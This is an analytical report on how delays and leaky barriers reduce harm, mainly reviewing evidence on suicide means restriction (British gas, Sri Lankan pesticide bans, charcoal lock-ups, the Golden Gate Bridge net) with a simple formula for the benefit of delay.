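# What Delay Is Worth: Evidence from Imperfect Barriers to Suicide, Gun Deaths, Weapons Programmes and AI Misuse

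## How a delay can reduce harm, and how to measure it

A leaky control is a barrier that some people get past at once and that only delays others. Many public safeguards work this way. A waiting period for buying a gun delays the buyer by a few days, but it doesn't delay someone who already has a gun at home. A government can get around export controls on nuclear equipment by smuggling the parts or learning to make them. AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but some users find ways past the refusals.

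All of these invite the same question. If a determined person gets through in the end, what has anyone gained?

Many people think that delaying access to a means of harm achieves little or nothing. *Perceptions of Firearm Accessibility and Suicide Among US Adults* reports answers from 3,925 adults in American households with guns, 36% of whom believed that removing access to guns would not have saved lives from suicide. Among gun owners the figure was 41%, and another 47% of owners thought that more than half of the people who attempted suicide would have found other means. Researchers use "substitution" for turning to another means when a control closes off the first, and "displacement" for moving to another place instead.

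The sceptics could be right about some controls and wrong about others. Whether they are right about a particular control depends on how many people it fails to slow, how long it delays the rest, how long those people go on wanting to do harm, and how much damage they can still do once they get through.

### Four ways a delay can pay

The simplest way a delay can reduce harm is by giving people time to stop wanting to act. According to *Controlling Access to Suicide Means*, the basic assumption behind restricting access is that it may put off an attempt until the dangerous period has passed. *Mapping the Timescale of Suicidal Thinking* provides fairly direct evidence on how long such periods last. Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues had 105 adults with recent suicidal thoughts answer short phone surveys over 42 days. Elevated states of suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average.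 Other kinds of intent, such as a government's wish for a bomb, can last for decades.

A delay also gives other people time to act. A relative might notice something, a doctor might start treatment, or the police might trace an order. This only works if somebody is paying attention. If a lock takes ten minutes to cut through and the guards need eight minutes to arrive, an alarm at the start lets them get there in time. Without an alarm, the guards don't know to come, and the extra ten minutes make no difference.

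Or the person may get past the barrier as determined as before, but by then software companies may have patched the flaw, or hospitals may have stocked the treatment. The attack still happens, but it does less damage than it would have done earlier.

Finally, even if nobody changes their mind and no defence improves, a delay can shorten harms that continue once they begin. A smuggling operation that would have lasted ten years lasts nine if it starts a year late and its end date stays the same. Similarly, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for American police, points out that even highly motivated offenders need time to scout new territory or learn new techniques, which means less crime in the near term. For a one-off harm, the gain is just the time before it happens, such as the extra year of life when a death comes a year later.

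### The formula

Set the harm that would happen with no control at 1. The harm that remains with a leaky control in place is then:

remaining harm = s + (1 − s) × 2^(−d/H) × h(d)

Here s is the leak share, the fraction of would-be harm that the control does not slow at all. The control delays the rest, 1 − s, by a time d. H is the half-life of intent, the time after which half of those who meant to do harm no longer mean to. After a delay of one half-life, half of the people held up are still trying, and after two half-lives a quarter are. The last term, h(d), is the harm per success after the delay divided by the harm per success now. If defences have improved enough to cut that harm by 30%, h(d) is 0.7.

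H and h(d) cover all four ways a delay can reduce harm. H includes the effects of lapsing intent and of help and arrest, which all take people out of the pool. The rates add, so 1/H = 1/H₁ + 1/H₂, where H₁ is the half-life from lapsing intent alone and H₂ the half-life from help and arrest alone. If H₁ and H₂ are both two days, H is one day, so half of the people leave the pool each day. h(d) includes the effects of better defences and a later start. For a harm that would run at a steady rate until a fixed date, a time T away, h(d) is 1 − d/T.

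People who switch to another route lose no time, so they belong in s, but they count at the harm of the new route. *Means restriction for suicide prevention* (2012), a review in the *Lancet*, concluded that many people do not switch at all, and that those who do tend to choose less deadly means. Suppose s is 0.4 and half of that share is people who switch to something half as deadly. The first term of the formula drops from 0.4 to 0.3, while the 1 − s in the second term stays at 0.6, because the control still delays the same people. If the new route were more harmful, the first term would rise, and a control could in principle make things worse.

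### Three worked examples

Take a leak share of 0.4 throughout, with the people who leak through doing full harm.

If the delay is 3 days and the half-life is 1 day, roughly the situation of someone in a short crisis, three half-lives pass and an eighth of the people the control holds up are still trying. If harm per success is unchanged, the remaining harm is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.125 = 0.475, a cut of 52.5%.

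If the delay is still 3 days but the half-life is 5 years, as for a group that is patient and has a long-term plan, the delay lasts about 0.0016 of a half-life, and 99.9% of the group still mean to go ahead when it ends. With the same leak, the control now reduces harm by about 0.07%, compared with half when the half-life was shorter.

In the final example, attackers never give up, the delay is 6 months, and defences halve the harm per success every year. The middle term is 1 because nobody drops out. Over half a year, h(d) falls to the square root of one half, about 0.707. Remaining harm is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.707 = 0.824, a cut of about 17.6%. Delay can therefore reduce harm even when attackers never give up, provided that somebody uses the time to improve defences.

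With s at 0.4, a delay of any length can cut harm by at most 60%. In the first example, doubling the delay to 6 days raises the reduction from 52.5% to 59.1%, while keeping the delay at 3 days and halving the leak share to 0.2 raises it to 70%. Once a delay lasts a few half-lives, nearly all the further reduction available comes from lowering the leak share.

Assuming the same half-life for everybody is also crude. Coppersmith and colleagues found large differences between people in how often suicidal thinking rose and how long it stayed high. Suppose half of the people whom a control delays have a half-life of 1 day and half have one of 5 years. A 3-day delay then cuts harm by about 26%, and a 30-day delay cuts it by only about 30%. Most people with brief intent lose it in the first few days, and after that the delay affects almost only people who can easily outwait it.

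### What a study has to observe

Most of the evidence on leaky controls is expressed as an incidence rate ratio, the rate of an event after a measure divided by the rate before it. A ratio of 0.77 means the rate fell by 23%. To interpret a ratio, readers first need to know which events were counted.

Studies of suicide prevention often count deaths by the method or at the site that a measure targets. These counts show how well a barrier blocks its own route but not where people went instead, so researchers also need to count total harm. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* cites a finding that deaths by jumping fell 86% at bridges with barriers and rose 44% at sites without them, for a net fall of 28%. That net figure still leaves out anyone who changed method. In *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025)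 gathered 20 systematic reviews covering 179 separate studies, and found that 14 of the reviews had examined displacement or substitution. The other six had not, so they provide little evidence about total harm.

Crime researchers have usually tested whether displacement occurred, rather than how much. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that across 102 evaluations, researchers tested for some form of it 572 times and found it in 26% of the tests. CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, from a British research centre on security threats, reports it in 55% of the studies that measured it. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts tests and the other counts studies, and neither measures how much crime was displaced. A control that displaces a twentieth of the crime counts the same as one that displaces all of it. CREST advises practitioners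 to compare the harm a measure prevents with the harm it produces, and notes that the literature seldom reports this. Some displacement also never shows up in the data, for instance when offenders move to a jurisdiction that shares no records or switch to offences that victims rarely report.

Estimates of a rule's effect also need to account for what would have happened without it. Suppose suicides in a region fall from 100 a year to 77 after a new rule, a ratio of 0.77. If they fell from 100 to 90 in a similar region without the rule, the ratio attributable to the rule is 0.77 divided by 0.90, or about 0.86, which is a fall of 14% instead of 23%. Background trends can also distort estimates of substitution, because if deaths by other methods were already falling, that fall could mask some switching. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* found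 no convincing sign that people switched methods, but it also suggests that historical trends in other methods may explain many of the earlier findings of no substitution.

A comparison group is the best remedy, and *Systematic review of the impact of interventions changing access to lethal means* included only studies with a concurrent one. Where none exists, researchers can at least adjust for the earlier trend, as *Structural intervention at one bridge decreases the overall jumping suicide rate* did for a barrier in Melbourne. This assumes that the old trend would have continued. Steeg and colleagues rated 12 of the 20 reviews they examined as critically low in quality, mostly because of flaws in the reviewers' methods, such as not registering a protocol in advance.

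Researchers can't calculate the half-life of intent from rate ratios. They have to follow individuals, and the result depends heavily on how often they survey them. Using surveys spaced hours apart, Coppersmith and colleagues estimated that a state of severe suicidal desire lasted 9.5 hours on average. With surveys ten minutes apart, the estimate fell to 1.4 hours. If such states end at a constant rate, their half-life is about 0.69 times their average length, or roughly 6.6 hours on the first estimate and 1 hour on the second. A 3-hour wait would then outlast 27% of these states on the first estimate and 88% on the second, so infrequent surveys make short delays look much less effective than they are.

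Measuring the leak share requires counting both the people who never met the barrier, such as buyers who already own a gun, and those who went straight to another route. The term h(d) is probably the hardest to estimate, because it depends on how much damage an attack would have done earlier, against defences that have since changed. For a rare event, there may be no earlier attack to compare it with.

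### Attempts that are only postponed

The formula assumes that anyone who gives up during the wait gives up for good, which favours delay. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* makes a similar claim, that if help averts a fatal outcome during a suicidal crisis, the crisis will not be repeated. This is too strong, because participants in the phone-survey study had episodes that lasted hours but had had suicidal thoughts on a median of 1,825 days over their lives. *Temporal Dynamics of Internal vs External Entrapment in Suicidal Ideation* describes a theory that fits this pattern, in which acute crises come and go while an underlying vulnerability persists.

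Ryen and Vimefall (2025), in *Methodologies Employed in Economic Evaluation of Suicide Prevention Interventions*, call the problem "substitution over time". They reviewed 16 studies that compared the costs and benefits of suicide prevention over time horizons of one to 100 years. Three of these estimated the effect of restricting means, and each made a different assumption about switching to another method. Whitmer and Woods, who studied the Golden Gate Bridge, assumed that everyone the barrier stopped would try another method, and that 12 to 13% of the survivors would later die by suicide. Lee and colleagues allowed for a little switching after pesticide bans. Bandara and colleagues assumed that nobody stopped at an Australian bridge or cliff would switch or later die by suicide. Ryen and Vimefall think the first assumption probably understates the benefit and the last probably overstates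 it, but they say it is hard to tell which is closer to the truth.

The best available figures for later deaths come from a meta-analysis of 41 studies by Demesmaeker and colleagues. Of people who survived a suicide attempt, 2.8% died by suicide within one year, 5.6% within five and 7.4% within ten. More than nine in ten had not died by suicide after ten years, which is strong evidence against the idea that survivors will keep trying until they die. But about 62% of the suicides in that decade came after the first year, so studies that stop at twelve months, as many do, miss them. *Economic evaluations of preventive interventions for self-harm and suicide* (Le, Le and colleagues, 2026) found 69 evaluations. Those based on trials typically followed people for under a year, while those with horizons of five years to a lifetime were mostly models that rely on assumptions about later deaths.

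The formula can also include later deaths. Of the people who gave up during the delay, let r be the share who do the harm later. In the first worked example, an eighth of the people whom the control held up carried on and seven eighths gave up. With r at 7.4%, the remaining harm rises from 0.475 to 0.514, and the reduction shrinks from 52.5% to 48.6%. With r at 50%, the reduction would shrink to about 26%. The 7.4% is a stand-in, since it describes people who survived an attempt, and someone who turned back at a barrier may never have made one. It also matters whether anything besides the barrier changed. A fence or a waiting period alone doesn't address the underlying problem, but 11 of the 16 evaluations that Ryen and Vimefall reviewed concerned programmes that broadly addressed people's mental health or well-being, which may lower the risk of another attempt.

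## Restricting poisons: British gas, Sri Lankan pesticides and shop-counter rules

A government can restrict a poison by taking it off the market, or by leaving it on sale and making it slower to buy. Removing it involves little delay, because nobody can wait for a product that no longer exists. The people who would have used it either use something else or do nothing, and the number of deaths depends on how deadly the substitute is. A shop-counter rule keeps the product available to anyone willing to ask for it, so it is a better test of the effect of delay alone, but most of the good evidence concerns removal.

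### British domestic gas

Until the 1950s, British homes cooked and heated with coal gas, which contained a lot of carbon monoxide. As *Suicide and Deliberate Self-Harm* (Wells, 1981) describes, the gas industry began making gas from oil, which in time became much less toxic, and from 1958 it also brought in natural gas, which has almost no carbon monoxide. By 1971 natural gas made up 69% of the domestic supply, though none of these changes was meant to prevent suicide.

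Suicides by domestic gas peaked in 1958 and then fell as the gas became less toxic. The total suicide rate in England and Wales began to fall a few years later, from 121 deaths per million people in 1963 to 80 in 1970. Wells calculates that another 6,700 people would have died by suicide over those years if the rate had stayed at its 1963 level. Coroners don't seem to have simply relabelled the deaths, since accidental and undetermined deaths by gas did not rise to compensate.

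Kreitman's classic study, *The coal gas story* (1976), broke down suicide rates in England and Wales and in Scotland between 1960 and 1971 by method, age and sex. Gas suicides fell markedly in every group as the carbon monoxide content of the gas fell. Kreitman thought a simple causal explanation was likely. But suicides by other methods generally rose, and in some groups they rose a lot.

Clarke and Mayhew (1988) studied the case in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* because it bore on whether blocking one opportunity for crime just moves the crime elsewhere. They report that suicides fell 35%, from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975. Gas accounted for 40% of suicides in 1963 and almost none in 1975. By these figures, gas killed about 2,290 people in 1963, but total suicides fell by only 2,021, so deaths by other methods must have risen by roughly 265. Even if all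 of those people would otherwise have used gas, switching offset only about 12% of the fall in gas deaths.

On those figures, suicides by other methods rose by about 8%, but other estimates vary widely. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, the review of 62 studies cited in the previous section, lists rates that imply a 5% rise in other methods between 1962–63 and 1970–71. It also calculates a 28% rise from a different set of British data. If that whole 28% rise came from people switching methods, it would have cancelled a little under half of the gain.

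### How much of the fall was due to gas

Much else changed in Britain in the 1960s. General practitioners wrote 5.8 million prescriptions for antidepressants in 1970, up from 2.4 million in 1963. New client contacts at the Samaritans, a confidential listening charity, rose from 12,000 in 1964 to more than 156,000 in 1972. Ambulance crews got better at resuscitation, and doctors moved patients from barbiturates to safer sedatives.

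Wells finds problems with most of these rival explanations. An early study found that suicide fell in 15 towns with a Samaritans branch and rose in matched towns without one, but other researchers repeated it with new comparison towns and found no significant difference. Suicide also stopped falling in the early 1970s, while the Samaritans kept growing. Better emergency care and safer sedatives reached other countries too, yet a study for the World Health Organization found that suicide rose in 15 of 18 European countries between 1961–63 and 1972–74. In England and Wales it fell by 34%.

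That comparison also casts doubt on the gas explanation, because other countries detoxified their gas too. The table shows six cases from the review of 62 studies, with percentages calculated from the rates the review lists.

| Place and years | Gas share of suicides at the start | Change in suicides by other methods | Change in all suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 1962–63 to 1970–71 | 43% | +5% | −33% |
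| Scotland, 1962 to 1975 | 46% | +63% | −10% |
| Netherlands, 1962 to 1973 | 21% | +66% | +31% |
| Switzerland, 1954 to 1965 | 16% | −11% | −18% |
| Australia, 1960 to 1970 | 13% | +28% | +17% |
| West Germany, 1963 to 1976 | 12% | +26% | +12% |

Where gas accounted for an eighth of suicides, removing it could not have cut the total by more than an eighth, and an ordinary upward trend could easily hide a fall of that size. Scotland is harder to explain, because gas accounted for nearly half of suicides there and the total fell by only a tenth.

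Clarke and Mayhew (1989), in *Crime as Opportunity*, tried to work out whether people in Scotland and the Netherlands had switched methods or suicide there was rising anyway. They reasoned that people who switched from gas would mostly turn to other poisons, while a general rise would show up in every method. They concluded that a general rise had masked the effect of detoxification in both countries, but admitted that their evidence did not rule out switching.

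The most awkward evidence is preliminary Dutch research, reported by Wells, which found that suicide rose as much in provinces that had finished converting to natural gas as in those still waiting. Kreitman replied that gas had never been a popular means of suicide in the Netherlands, so removing it could not have made much difference. But by the rates in the table, gas accounted for about a fifth of Dutch suicides in 1962. If nobody had switched to another method, suicide should have risen visibly less in the converted provinces.

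In Britain, the background trend in suicide may have run in either direction. Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, found that suicides by methods other than gas closely followed unemployment between 1955 and 1980, with a correlation of 0.88. Unemployment rose in the 1960s, so suicide might have risen too if the gas had stayed toxic, in which case detoxification saved more lives than the raw fall suggests. But two series that both drift upwards will correlate whether or not one causes the other, and Kreitman and Platt thought the link was complex and probably indirect. Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel (2000), in *Method availability and the prevention of suicide*, found the opposite trend among older men. Their suicides by every other method except overdose fell along with those by gas, and detoxification can't explain the fall in those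 other methods. Among women and younger men, a rise in overdose deaths partly offset the fall in gas deaths.

*Suicide epidemics*, a study of newly emerging methods, covers the period when gas suicide first became common. Between 1919 and 1935, the rate of suicide by gassing among men in England and Wales rose by 7.4 per 100,000. The total male suicide rate rose by 6.5, and the rate for all other methods hardly changed. Most of the gas deaths therefore seem to have added to the existing total, which suggests that later removing the method made some difference.

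Detoxification very probably reduced total suicide in England and Wales, but the size of the reduction is much less certain than the usual account suggests. In a December 2025 overview of systematic reviews, Steeg and colleagues accept that detoxification reduced suicides by gas, but they also report evidence that people switched methods. Suicides by other methods rose in eight of the 13 countries with usable figures.

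### Sri Lanka's pesticide bans

In the mid-1990s Sri Lanka's suicide rate was among the highest in the world, at 47 per 100,000 people. Pesticides, which many small farmers keep at home, caused roughly 80% of the deaths. The government deliberately restricted them, banning the most toxic products in stages from the 1980s. Weerasinghe, Pearson and colleagues (2020), in *Emerging pesticides responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka*, cite an estimate that the suicide rate has fallen by 70% and 93,000 lives have been saved since 1995, mainly because of these regulations.

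An estimate of lives saved over two decades depends heavily on what the suicide rate would have been without the bans. The effect of a single round of bans is easier to check. Knipe, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Suicide prevention through means restriction*, used police records to study three pesticides that Sri Lanka phased out between 2008 and 2011. From 2011 to 2015, pesticide suicides fell by 50%, from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000. Suicides by other methods rose by 2%, from 9.9 to 10.1 per 100,000, and the overall suicide rate fell by 21%.

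The 2% makes it look as though hardly anyone switched, but it compares 2015 with 2011 and ignores the earlier trend. Suicides by other methods had been falling before the bans. When Knipe and colleagues extended the 2001–2010 trend forward, they found:

- 937 fewer pesticide suicides than expected in 2015, a ratio of 0.49
- 394 more suicides by other methods than expected, a ratio of 1.23
- 495 fewer suicides in total, a ratio of 0.86, with a 95% confidence interval of 191 to 828 fewer

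Switching to other methods may have cancelled around 40% of the gain. The paper's text gives a larger excess for other methods, 43% or 645 deaths, but the 394 in its table fits the total better. The result also depends on when the "after" period begins. If it begins in 2008, when the phase-out started, total suicides in 2015 are 26% below trend instead of 14%. The study has no comparison country, so it has to assume that the old trend would have continued, but total suicides fell in every version of the analysis.

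Steeg and colleagues conclude that an outright ban appears to be the most effective way to restrict pesticides. A review they rated as high quality found strong evidence that bans reduce suicide, including evidence from studies that accounted for earlier trends. In the better studies, pesticide suicides fell by 28 to 61% and total suicides by 7 to 45%.

### When a ban makes things worse

The government later banned four more pesticides from 2015. These were much less toxic to people who swallowed them and were banned for reasons unrelated to suicide, which allowed researchers to compare the two rounds of bans.

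*Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka* (Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues, 2024) followed 79,780 patients treated for deliberate self-poisoning at ten hospitals between 2002 and 2019. After the bans on the three highly hazardous products, the share of patients who had taken a pesticide fell by 15%, adjusted for age and sex. Case fatality, the proportion of pesticide patients who died, fell by 67%. After the bans on the less toxic products, the share who had taken a pesticide did not change, but case fatality roughly doubled (ratio 1.98, 95% confidence interval 1.39 to 2.83). It was still 38% lower than before any of the bans.

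The likely explanation is that farmers still needed to kill insects, so they bought whatever replaced the banned products and kept it at home, where a person in crisis could reach it. Weerasinghe and colleagues examined 337 suicides in a rural district between 2011 and 2016. Among the deaths for which they could identify a pesticide, the share from two replacement insecticides rose from 44% to 68% over those years. These two killed a higher proportion of the people who took them than one of the products they had replaced did. The replacements for the banned weedkillers seem to have been much safer, since the team recorded no deaths from them.

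Banning a poison can increase deaths if people switch to a deadlier one. Suppose 1,000 people a year take a product that kills 4% of them, so 40 die. After a ban, 80% of them take a substitute that kills 8%, and the others take nothing. Now 64 die. A ban increases deaths if the share of people who switch, multiplied by the fatality rate of the substitute, is greater than the fatality rate of the original. If the substitute is twice as deadly, this happens when more than half of people switch. With farm chemicals the share is probably high, because the farmer switches products at the shop, often long before anyone in the household is in crisis.

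The hospital study can't show that the later bans raised total suicides, because it covers only people who reached one of ten referral hospitals. Recruitment also dropped after 2016 when funding ran short, although the results held when the researchers excluded later years. Weerasinghe and colleagues claim only that suicide kept falling but would have fallen faster if the government had left one of the less toxic insecticides on sale. Harvard School of Public Health's *Means Reduction Saves Lives* warns more generally that restricting a method with very low lethality could increase suicide overall if people substitute a deadlier one.

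### Locking up charcoal in Hong Kong and Taiwan

The effect of delay can be tested only if the product remains available. Suicide by charcoal burning first appeared in Hong Kong in 1998 and spread quickly. In Taiwan, deaths by this method rose from 69 in 1999 to 777 in 2002. Shops sold barbecue charcoal on open shelves.

Yip, Law and colleagues (2010), in *Restricting the means of suicide by charcoal burning*, ran a controlled trial in two neighbouring Hong Kong districts of about half a million people each. For 12 months, the major shops in Tuen Mun locked their charcoal away, so customers had to ask an assistant for it. Shops in the other district, Yuen Long, sold it as usual. A later paper on Taiwan puts the extra time needed to buy charcoal this way at 10 to 15 minutes.

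Charcoal suicides in Tuen Mun fell by 53.5%, from 4.3 to 2.0 per 100,000, a statistically significant drop. Yuen Long had no significant fall in charcoal suicides. Total suicides fell by 31.8% in Tuen Mun and by 1.6% in Yuen Long.

This is a remarkable result for a fifteen-minute wait, but it needs careful reading. In a district that size, a drop of 2.3 per 100,000 is about a dozen deaths. The fall was statistically significant in Tuen Mun and not in the other district, but that doesn't show a significant difference between the two. The fall in total suicides is also suspiciously large. The rate fell by 31.8%, from about 17.9 to 12.2 per 100,000, and charcoal accounts for only 2.3 of that 5.7-point drop. Yip and colleagues attribute the difference between the districts mainly to charcoal, but more than half of Tuen Mun's fall came from methods that the locked cabinets didn't restrict. Some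 of that was presumably chance, which may also have exaggerated the fall in charcoal deaths.

New Taipei City, with 3.9 million people, tried the same thing on a much larger scale in May 2012. In *Assessing the Efficacy of Restricting Access to Barbecue Charcoal for Suicide Prevention*, Chen, Chen and colleagues compared New Taipei over the next 20 months with neighbouring Taipei City and with Kaohsiung, about 400 kilometres to the south. Charcoal suicides in New Taipei fell by 37%, from 6.2 to 3.9 per 100,000. The team estimated a 30% reduction relative to Kaohsiung after adjusting for trends, with a 95% confidence interval of 14 to 44%. Suicides by other methods did not rise. They estimated that the measure saved 91 lives.

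However, the estimated effect depends heavily on the comparison city. Charcoal suicides also fell in Taipei City, from 3.5 to 2.5 per 100,000, without any restrictions. A simple comparison with Kaohsiung gives a 29% reduction for New Taipei, while the same comparison with Taipei City gives only 12%. Which estimate is right depends on why the rate fell in Taipei City. Chen and colleagues suggest that news of the scheme may have deterred people in Taipei City as well as New Taipei, which would make Kaohsiung the fairer comparison. They also suggest that this method of suicide may have stopped spreading by itself. If that happened in the Taipei area first, the 12% estimate is closer to the truth.

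Other weaknesses could make the effect of delay look smaller or larger than it was. The scheme was voluntary, many small shops ignored it, and anyone could go to the next city, so the locked cabinets may have helped the people who encountered them more than the averages suggest. But the city also gave out leaflets about mental health care and encouraged shop staff to look out for distressed customers, so some of the effect may have nothing to do with delay. The Hong Kong trial was smaller, but its results are less likely to reflect influences like these, because neither the staff nor the residents knew about the trial.

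Chen and colleagues describe their findings as strong evidence. Steeg and colleagues are more cautious, citing a review that rated the certainty of the evidence as low, although all three of its studies of charcoal restrictions reported fewer charcoal suicides. That rating seems about right. The trials make it plausible that a trivial obstacle saves lives, but they don't show how many.

Hong Kong never extended the scheme to the whole city. Managers of the shop chains worried about space and lost sales. In a University of Hong Kong press release, Paul Yip, who led the trial, appealed to supermarkets to bring it back.

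### Smaller packs, licences and locked boxes

In 1998 Britain limited how much paracetamol, a common painkiller, a shop could sell in one pack. People could still buy it without a prescription. The limit was meant to leave someone acting on impulse with less of it to hand.

The evidence is fairly good that the pack limits reduced hospital admissions. Steeg and colleagues cite a review in which five of six studies found falls of 11 to 31%. The same review found mixed results on deaths and concluded that pack limits alone may not be enough. Most of its studies followed people for only a year or two. Later research is more favourable, and the review of 62 studies calculates a ratio of 0.60 for paracetamol suicides in England and Wales, a 40% fall, using data up to 2009. But deaths from other medicines and poisons were falling over the same years, so the pack limits probably don't account for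 the whole fall. Paracetamol is still involved in about a third of self-poisoning cases in British hospitals.

Purchase licences have had less consistent results. In 1972 Britain began requiring an occupational licence to buy one concentrated weedkiller, but suicides using it rose from between five and ten in 1971 to 30 in 1977. In Finland, suicides using an insecticide fell by about four fifths in the years after a similar rule. The review of 62 studies concluded that bans on pesticides work better than licences, which makes sense if the licence holders are farmers who keep the product at home.

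The most discouraging result for delay comes from a cluster-randomised trial in Sri Lanka, in which researchers gave households secure containers for their pesticides. The trial assigned whole communities by chance, which avoids many of the problems with before-and-after studies. Weerasinghe and colleagues report that better storage did not reduce pesticide self-poisoning. A locked box at home and a locked cabinet in a shop both add a few minutes. The results may differ because the person in crisis may have the key at home, while in a shop they have to ask someone.

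### Lower lethality or time for the crisis to pass

If a control works by making attempts less deadly, deaths should fall while attempts stay about the same. If it works by giving people time to change their minds, attempts should fall as well.

For gas and pesticides, most of the evidence suggests that deaths fell because self-harm became less lethal, not less common. Between 1963 and 1970, suicide in England and Wales fell by a third, while hospital cases of poisoning doubled from about 46,000 a year to 93,000. Those cases include accidents, but there is no sign in the figures that fewer people were harming themselves. In Samoa, according to *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality*, suicides rose when a highly toxic weedkiller arrived and fell after the government banned it, but suicide attempts did not follow that pattern. Sri Lankan hospital figures allow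 a rough estimate of how much each factor contributed. The first bans cut the pesticide share of self-poisonings by 15% and the proportion of pesticide patients who died by 67%. Together, these changes reduced pesticide deaths per self-poisoning patient by 72%, and the lower fatality accounts for nearly all of that fall.

Charcoal is the best candidate for an effect of time, since the product on sale was as dangerous as before. Yet the delay looks too short to explain the results. The phone-survey study in the previous section implied that severe suicidal desire has a half-life of about an hour. With that half-life and no leaks, a wait of 10 to 15 minutes should cut suicides by 11 to 16%. Waiting alone could explain the 53.5% fall in Hong Kong only if the half-life were between 9 and 14 minutes. Intent may be that brief for some people who go to a shop, but it seems more likely that the wait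 was only part of the obstacle. Customers had to speak to somebody, and some may have looked at the shelf, found no charcoal and gone home. Chen and colleagues cite interviews in which more than half of the people who had survived an attempt with charcoal had not considered any other method, so for people like them, not seeing charcoal on the shelf may have had almost the same effect as a ban.

The two kinds of control also seem to have worked on different people. Gunnell and colleagues found that suicide fell most strikingly among older men after the British gas change. In New Taipei, charcoal suicides fell in every age and sex group except men over 65, and Chen and colleagues suggest that older men tend to have stronger intent. These are different countries half a century apart, and some of the British fall had other causes. But we would expect this pattern if a determined person can wait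 for a shop assistant but has no way to make harmless gas toxic again.

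## The Golden Gate Bridge and other barriers at suicide sites

For decades, opponents of a barrier on San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge said that anyone it stopped would "just go someplace else". The claim is more plausible here than it was for British gas, because a barrier on one bridge leaves every other site and method available. If the opponents were right, the leak share in the formula would be close to 1.

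### People whom someone stopped at the bridge

Richard Seiden tested the claim in 1978, long before the bridge had a barrier, by tracing 515 people who were stopped while attempting suicide there. The attempts took place between the bridge's opening in 1937 and the end of 1971, when the follow-up also ended. For comparison, Seiden followed 184 people treated at a large city hospital in 1956 and 1957 after attempts elsewhere. About 5% of the people stopped at the bridge later died by suicide, while about 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes.

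That 5% means the people Seiden traced remained in much more danger of suicide than most. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* (Purtle, Mauri and colleagues, 2025) reports 49,449 American suicides in 2022, or about 15 per 100,000 people. At that rate, roughly 0.3% of a group would die by suicide in 20 years. But if everyone Seiden traced had gone someplace else to attempt suicide, far more than 5% would have died.

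The study has some serious limits. The people who were restrained may have been more hesitant than those nobody reached in time. A police officer or a passer-by can also do things that a fence can't, and some of the 515 received treatment afterwards. Seiden's result counts only deaths, so it doesn't show how many people made another attempt and survived. A sceptical commentary on the medical news site MDedge gives the median follow-up as 26 years, which can hardly be right, because half of the 515 would have had to come to the bridge before 1946.

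Still, 5% is probably a better value than the earlier 7.4% for r, the share who give up during a delay but do the harm later, because the people in this study had been turned back. With r at 5%, harm still falls by about 50% in the first worked example. The study is weaker evidence about the half-life of intent. A half-life of several years is very unlikely for most of the group, since they had other means available and plenty of time, but the study can't show whether it was closer to an hour or a month.

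### How long people plan

Another way to study intent is to ask people who have attempted suicide when the idea came to them. Otsuka, Nakamura and colleagues (2015), in *The characteristics of the suicide attempter according to the onset time*, did this for 2,274 people treated in emergency departments in northern Japan between 2002 and 2014. The idea had come on the same day as the attempt for 60% of them, two to seven days before for 22%, and more than a week before for 19%. Rajapakse, Griffiths and Christensen (2013), in *Characteristics of non-fatal self-poisoning in Sri Lanka*, also found that many people had considered the attempt only briefly beforehand.

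These intervals show how quickly people acted, not how long they would have stayed determined if something had stopped them. Someone who acts an hour after the idea occurs to them might have given it up in another hour or held on to it for a month. The phone surveys described earlier are better evidence on duration because they followed suicidal states until they passed. In the Japanese figures, 62% of the same-day group had attempted suicide before, so we can't assume they had been well until that day.

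The main objection is that planned attempts are more dangerous. Otsuka and colleagues classed 25% of the attempts that people had considered for more than a week as highly dangerous, against 9.5% of the same-day attempts. The death rates in the two groups were 3.3% and 1.2%. The same-day group accounted for 60% of the attempts but only 16 of the 36 deaths, or 44%. These figures exclude another 52 people who died and whose planning time could not be established. With them included, the same-day share of deaths could be anywhere from 18% to 77%.

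A barrier's value depends on each group's share of deaths rather than its share of attempts. Suppose the half-life of intent is 6 hours for the same-day group, 3 days for the middle group and 30 days for the longest planners. A barrier that delayed everyone by a day would then stop 61% of attempts. If we weight the groups by their share of the 36 deaths instead, it would prevent 46% of deaths. The half-lives are invented, but the gap between the two results comes from the Japanese data. Studies that count attempts will tend to overstate how many deaths a short delay prevents.

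### The Golden Gate net

Workers finished installing a steel net along the bridge in January 2024. It cost $224 million, according to KTVU's *Golden Gate Bridge suicide prevention net a success two years in*. *Change in suicides during and after the installation of barriers* (Shin, Pirkis and colleagues, 2025) compares monthly suicides before, during and after the work. It also counts the times when staff or others stepped in to stop someone who seemed to be in a suicidal crisis. The table adds figures for 2025, with deaths from the bridge authority, as reported in *Golden Gate Bridge deaths by suicide down 87%* (Rodríguez, 2026), and interventions from KTVU.

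| Period | Deaths a month | Interventions a month |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work (January 2000 to July 2018) | 2.48 | 8.2 |
| During the work (August 2018 to December 2023) | 1.83 | 14.4 |
| First year with the net (2024) | 0.67 | 11.0 |
| Second year with the net (2025) | 0.33 | 7.8 |

The Golden Gate Bridge had 8 suicides in 2024 and 4 in 2025, compared with about 30 a year before. The 2024 count is 0.27 times the earlier annual figure, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.54. The further drop in 2025 may be due to chance. If the underlying rate were the same in both years, a split at least as uneven as eight and four would occur about two times in five.

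The total for 2026 isn't available yet. The local news site SFist reported one death in the first 20 days of January (*Two Years In, Golden Gate Bridge Suicide Prevention Nets*, 2026). In November, surfers and the Coast Guard rescued a man who had gone over the side (Maxwell, *Surfers Help Rescue Person From Water After Jump From Golden Gate Bridge*, 2026).

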